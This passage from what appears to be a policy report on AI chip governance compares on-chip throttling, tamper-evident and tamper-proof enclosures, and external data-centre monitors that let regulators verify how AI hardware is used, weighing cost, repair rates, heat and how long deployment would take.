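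Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, tested a related idea on a simulated Nvidia A100. Restricting the chip's fast on-chip memory to one-eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80 percent, and the extra circuits were tiny. This suggests that designers could build a penalty milder than a complete stop. But the study assumes that nobody can alter the circuits, so it provides no evidence about tampering.

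Any protection built into the chip will take years to have much effect. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new hardware to all leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If chipmakers started in January 2027, the protected chips would displace the older ones for that work sometime between late 2030 and late 2034.

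### Enclosures around the chips

Regulators could also add protection around chips that already exist. The table compares two kinds of enclosure with a separate monitoring device.

| Protection | What happens if the owner breaks the rules | What it requires | Could it work with existing chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Opening it leaves a mark for an inspector to find | Inspections | Yes |
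| Tamper-proof enclosure | It keeps the owner out or disables the chip | Cooling, and usually a battery for the sensors | Possibly, though some designs need a new chip |
| Separate monitor | Its readings don't match the work the owner declared | Physical security, inspections and records of the work | Yes |

Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure is enough if the regulator only needs to verify how an owner has used the chips. If the chips must obey a rule in future regardless of what the owner wants, the enclosure must be able to disable them. Otherwise, an owner who breaks the seals the day after an inspection can use the chips freely until the next one, and an owner who no longer cares about being caught can keep using them after that.

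Tamper-evident enclosures are easier to build because they probably need no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Nuclear inspectors already use seals and cameras that could be adapted. People have found ways around some Cold War seals, but secretly defeating the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips would be difficult. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes combining attestation from the chips, tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could view, and verifiable records of who enters the data centre.

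CNAS recommends starting with tamper-evident chips and working towards tamper-proof ones. Ansari goes further and argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for international agreements, as it is in nuclear inspection. Tamper evidence is reasonable for a state that lets inspectors in, but it doesn't help with smuggled chips that inspectors will never see.

Repairs complicate both kinds of enclosure. If each chip has a 5 percent chance of failing in a year, an enclosure with eight chips has a 34 percent chance of at least one failure that year. For 72 chips, the number in one of Nvidia's large racks, the chance is about 98 percent. Someone must then open the enclosure, ideally with an inspector present, or the owner must do without the failed chips. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips from the start. At the same failure rate, a 72-chip enclosure would lose about ten in three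 years.

A tamper-proof enclosure has sensors, such as a fine electrical mesh in its walls, that detect an attempt to open it. Deleting the chip's secret keys in response may be enough to protect data or prevent forged reports, but it won't necessarily stop an owner who only wants the chip to compute. To stop that owner, the enclosure has to damage the chip permanently, for example by blowing fuses that the chip can't work without.

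False alarms are expensive if the response to tampering permanently damages the chips. If a faulty sensor triggers that response in an enclosure with 72 chips, the owner loses about $2.2 million of hardware at $30,000 per chip. The sensors also need power during shipping and storage, or the owner could wait until they stop working and then tamper with the chips.

Heat is another difficulty. Nvidia's B200 can give off 1,200 watts, so the enclosure has to let air or liquid carry heat out without leaving an opening for tools.

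The best existing enclosures protect much smaller devices that handle cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne counted four on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government security standard. Nobody has publicly broken these four, although somebody did break an older IBM model. Their makers publish little about the protection, so outsiders can't easily judge it. One of Baker and colleagues' interviewees, speaking about hardware security modules in general, said that researchers had broken every one they had got hold of. Petrie and Aarne think governments could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but can't estimate how much it would cost to break each additional device.

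There is less evidence for AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues reported in 2025 that nobody had extensively tested existing protections on high-performance chips of this kind. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that uses radio waves to detect intrusion, but its detection tests had used only metal probes. TamperSec says it develops enclosures for AI hardware that prevent even nanometre-scale changes to chips. The claim comes from a job advertisement that jonathan h posted on LessWrong, so a regulator should ask the company for independent test results.

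Commercial demand may help improve tamper resistance. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for protecting valuable AI models, calls for chips that keep a model safe even under physical attack. Owners who fear theft of their models therefore have a reason to pay for better enclosures. But they will probably want to be able to open the enclosures themselves, which a regulator has to prevent.

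### Monitors outside the chip

With a separate monitor, a regulator does not have to trust the AI chip. The monitor can record the data that chips exchange or measure the power they draw, and the regulator can compare the readings with the work the owner has declared. Baker and colleagues favour this approach for existing hardware because engineers can design the monitor for security alone and add it later. If the regulator can see that the chips are doing only permitted work, it does not need to know exactly which firmware is running.

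Outside readings are imprecise, so an owner might hide a small share of the work. Putting a monitor on every chip could mean making and installing millions of devices, while using one per rack would be cheaper but would reveal less.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for an entire data centre that hashes everything passing between the AI chips and the outside world. The auditor receives only the hashes, but can later require the owner to submit the original data to a secure facility for checking. If the owner submits altered data, its hashes won't match those the auditor holds.

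Optical splitters let the owner see everything the monitor sends to the auditor, so neither side has to trust the other's processor. This matters because a 2026 survey cited by Cankaya and colleagues found no single way to prove a chip free of hidden weaknesses, at least against a highly capable attacker. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about a few months' employment of a small engineering team, plus a fairly small amount for parts.

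Monitors also need physical protection, because the owner could run another cable around them. The design assumes that guards or cameras prevent this. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on a similar system built from ordinary parts, also treats access controls and inspections as prerequisites. Inspectors would have to check the wiring, but not the inside of every chip.

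*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, explains that devices that intercept network traffic work only if they catch all or almost all communication. An inspector therefore has to look for hidden cables even if the declared ones are correctly connected.

A monitor on the outside connection is of limited use at an isolated site. It can reveal that the owner is sending out the results of undeclared work, but a site with no connection sends nothing, and the owner may only need the results inside the building. The regulator would need monitors on the internal network or the power supply, and inspectors to collect the readings. An owner who expels the inspectors can disconnect those monitors without opening any chips. A licence check inside the chip would still work after the inspectors left, until the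 owner found a way to defeat it.
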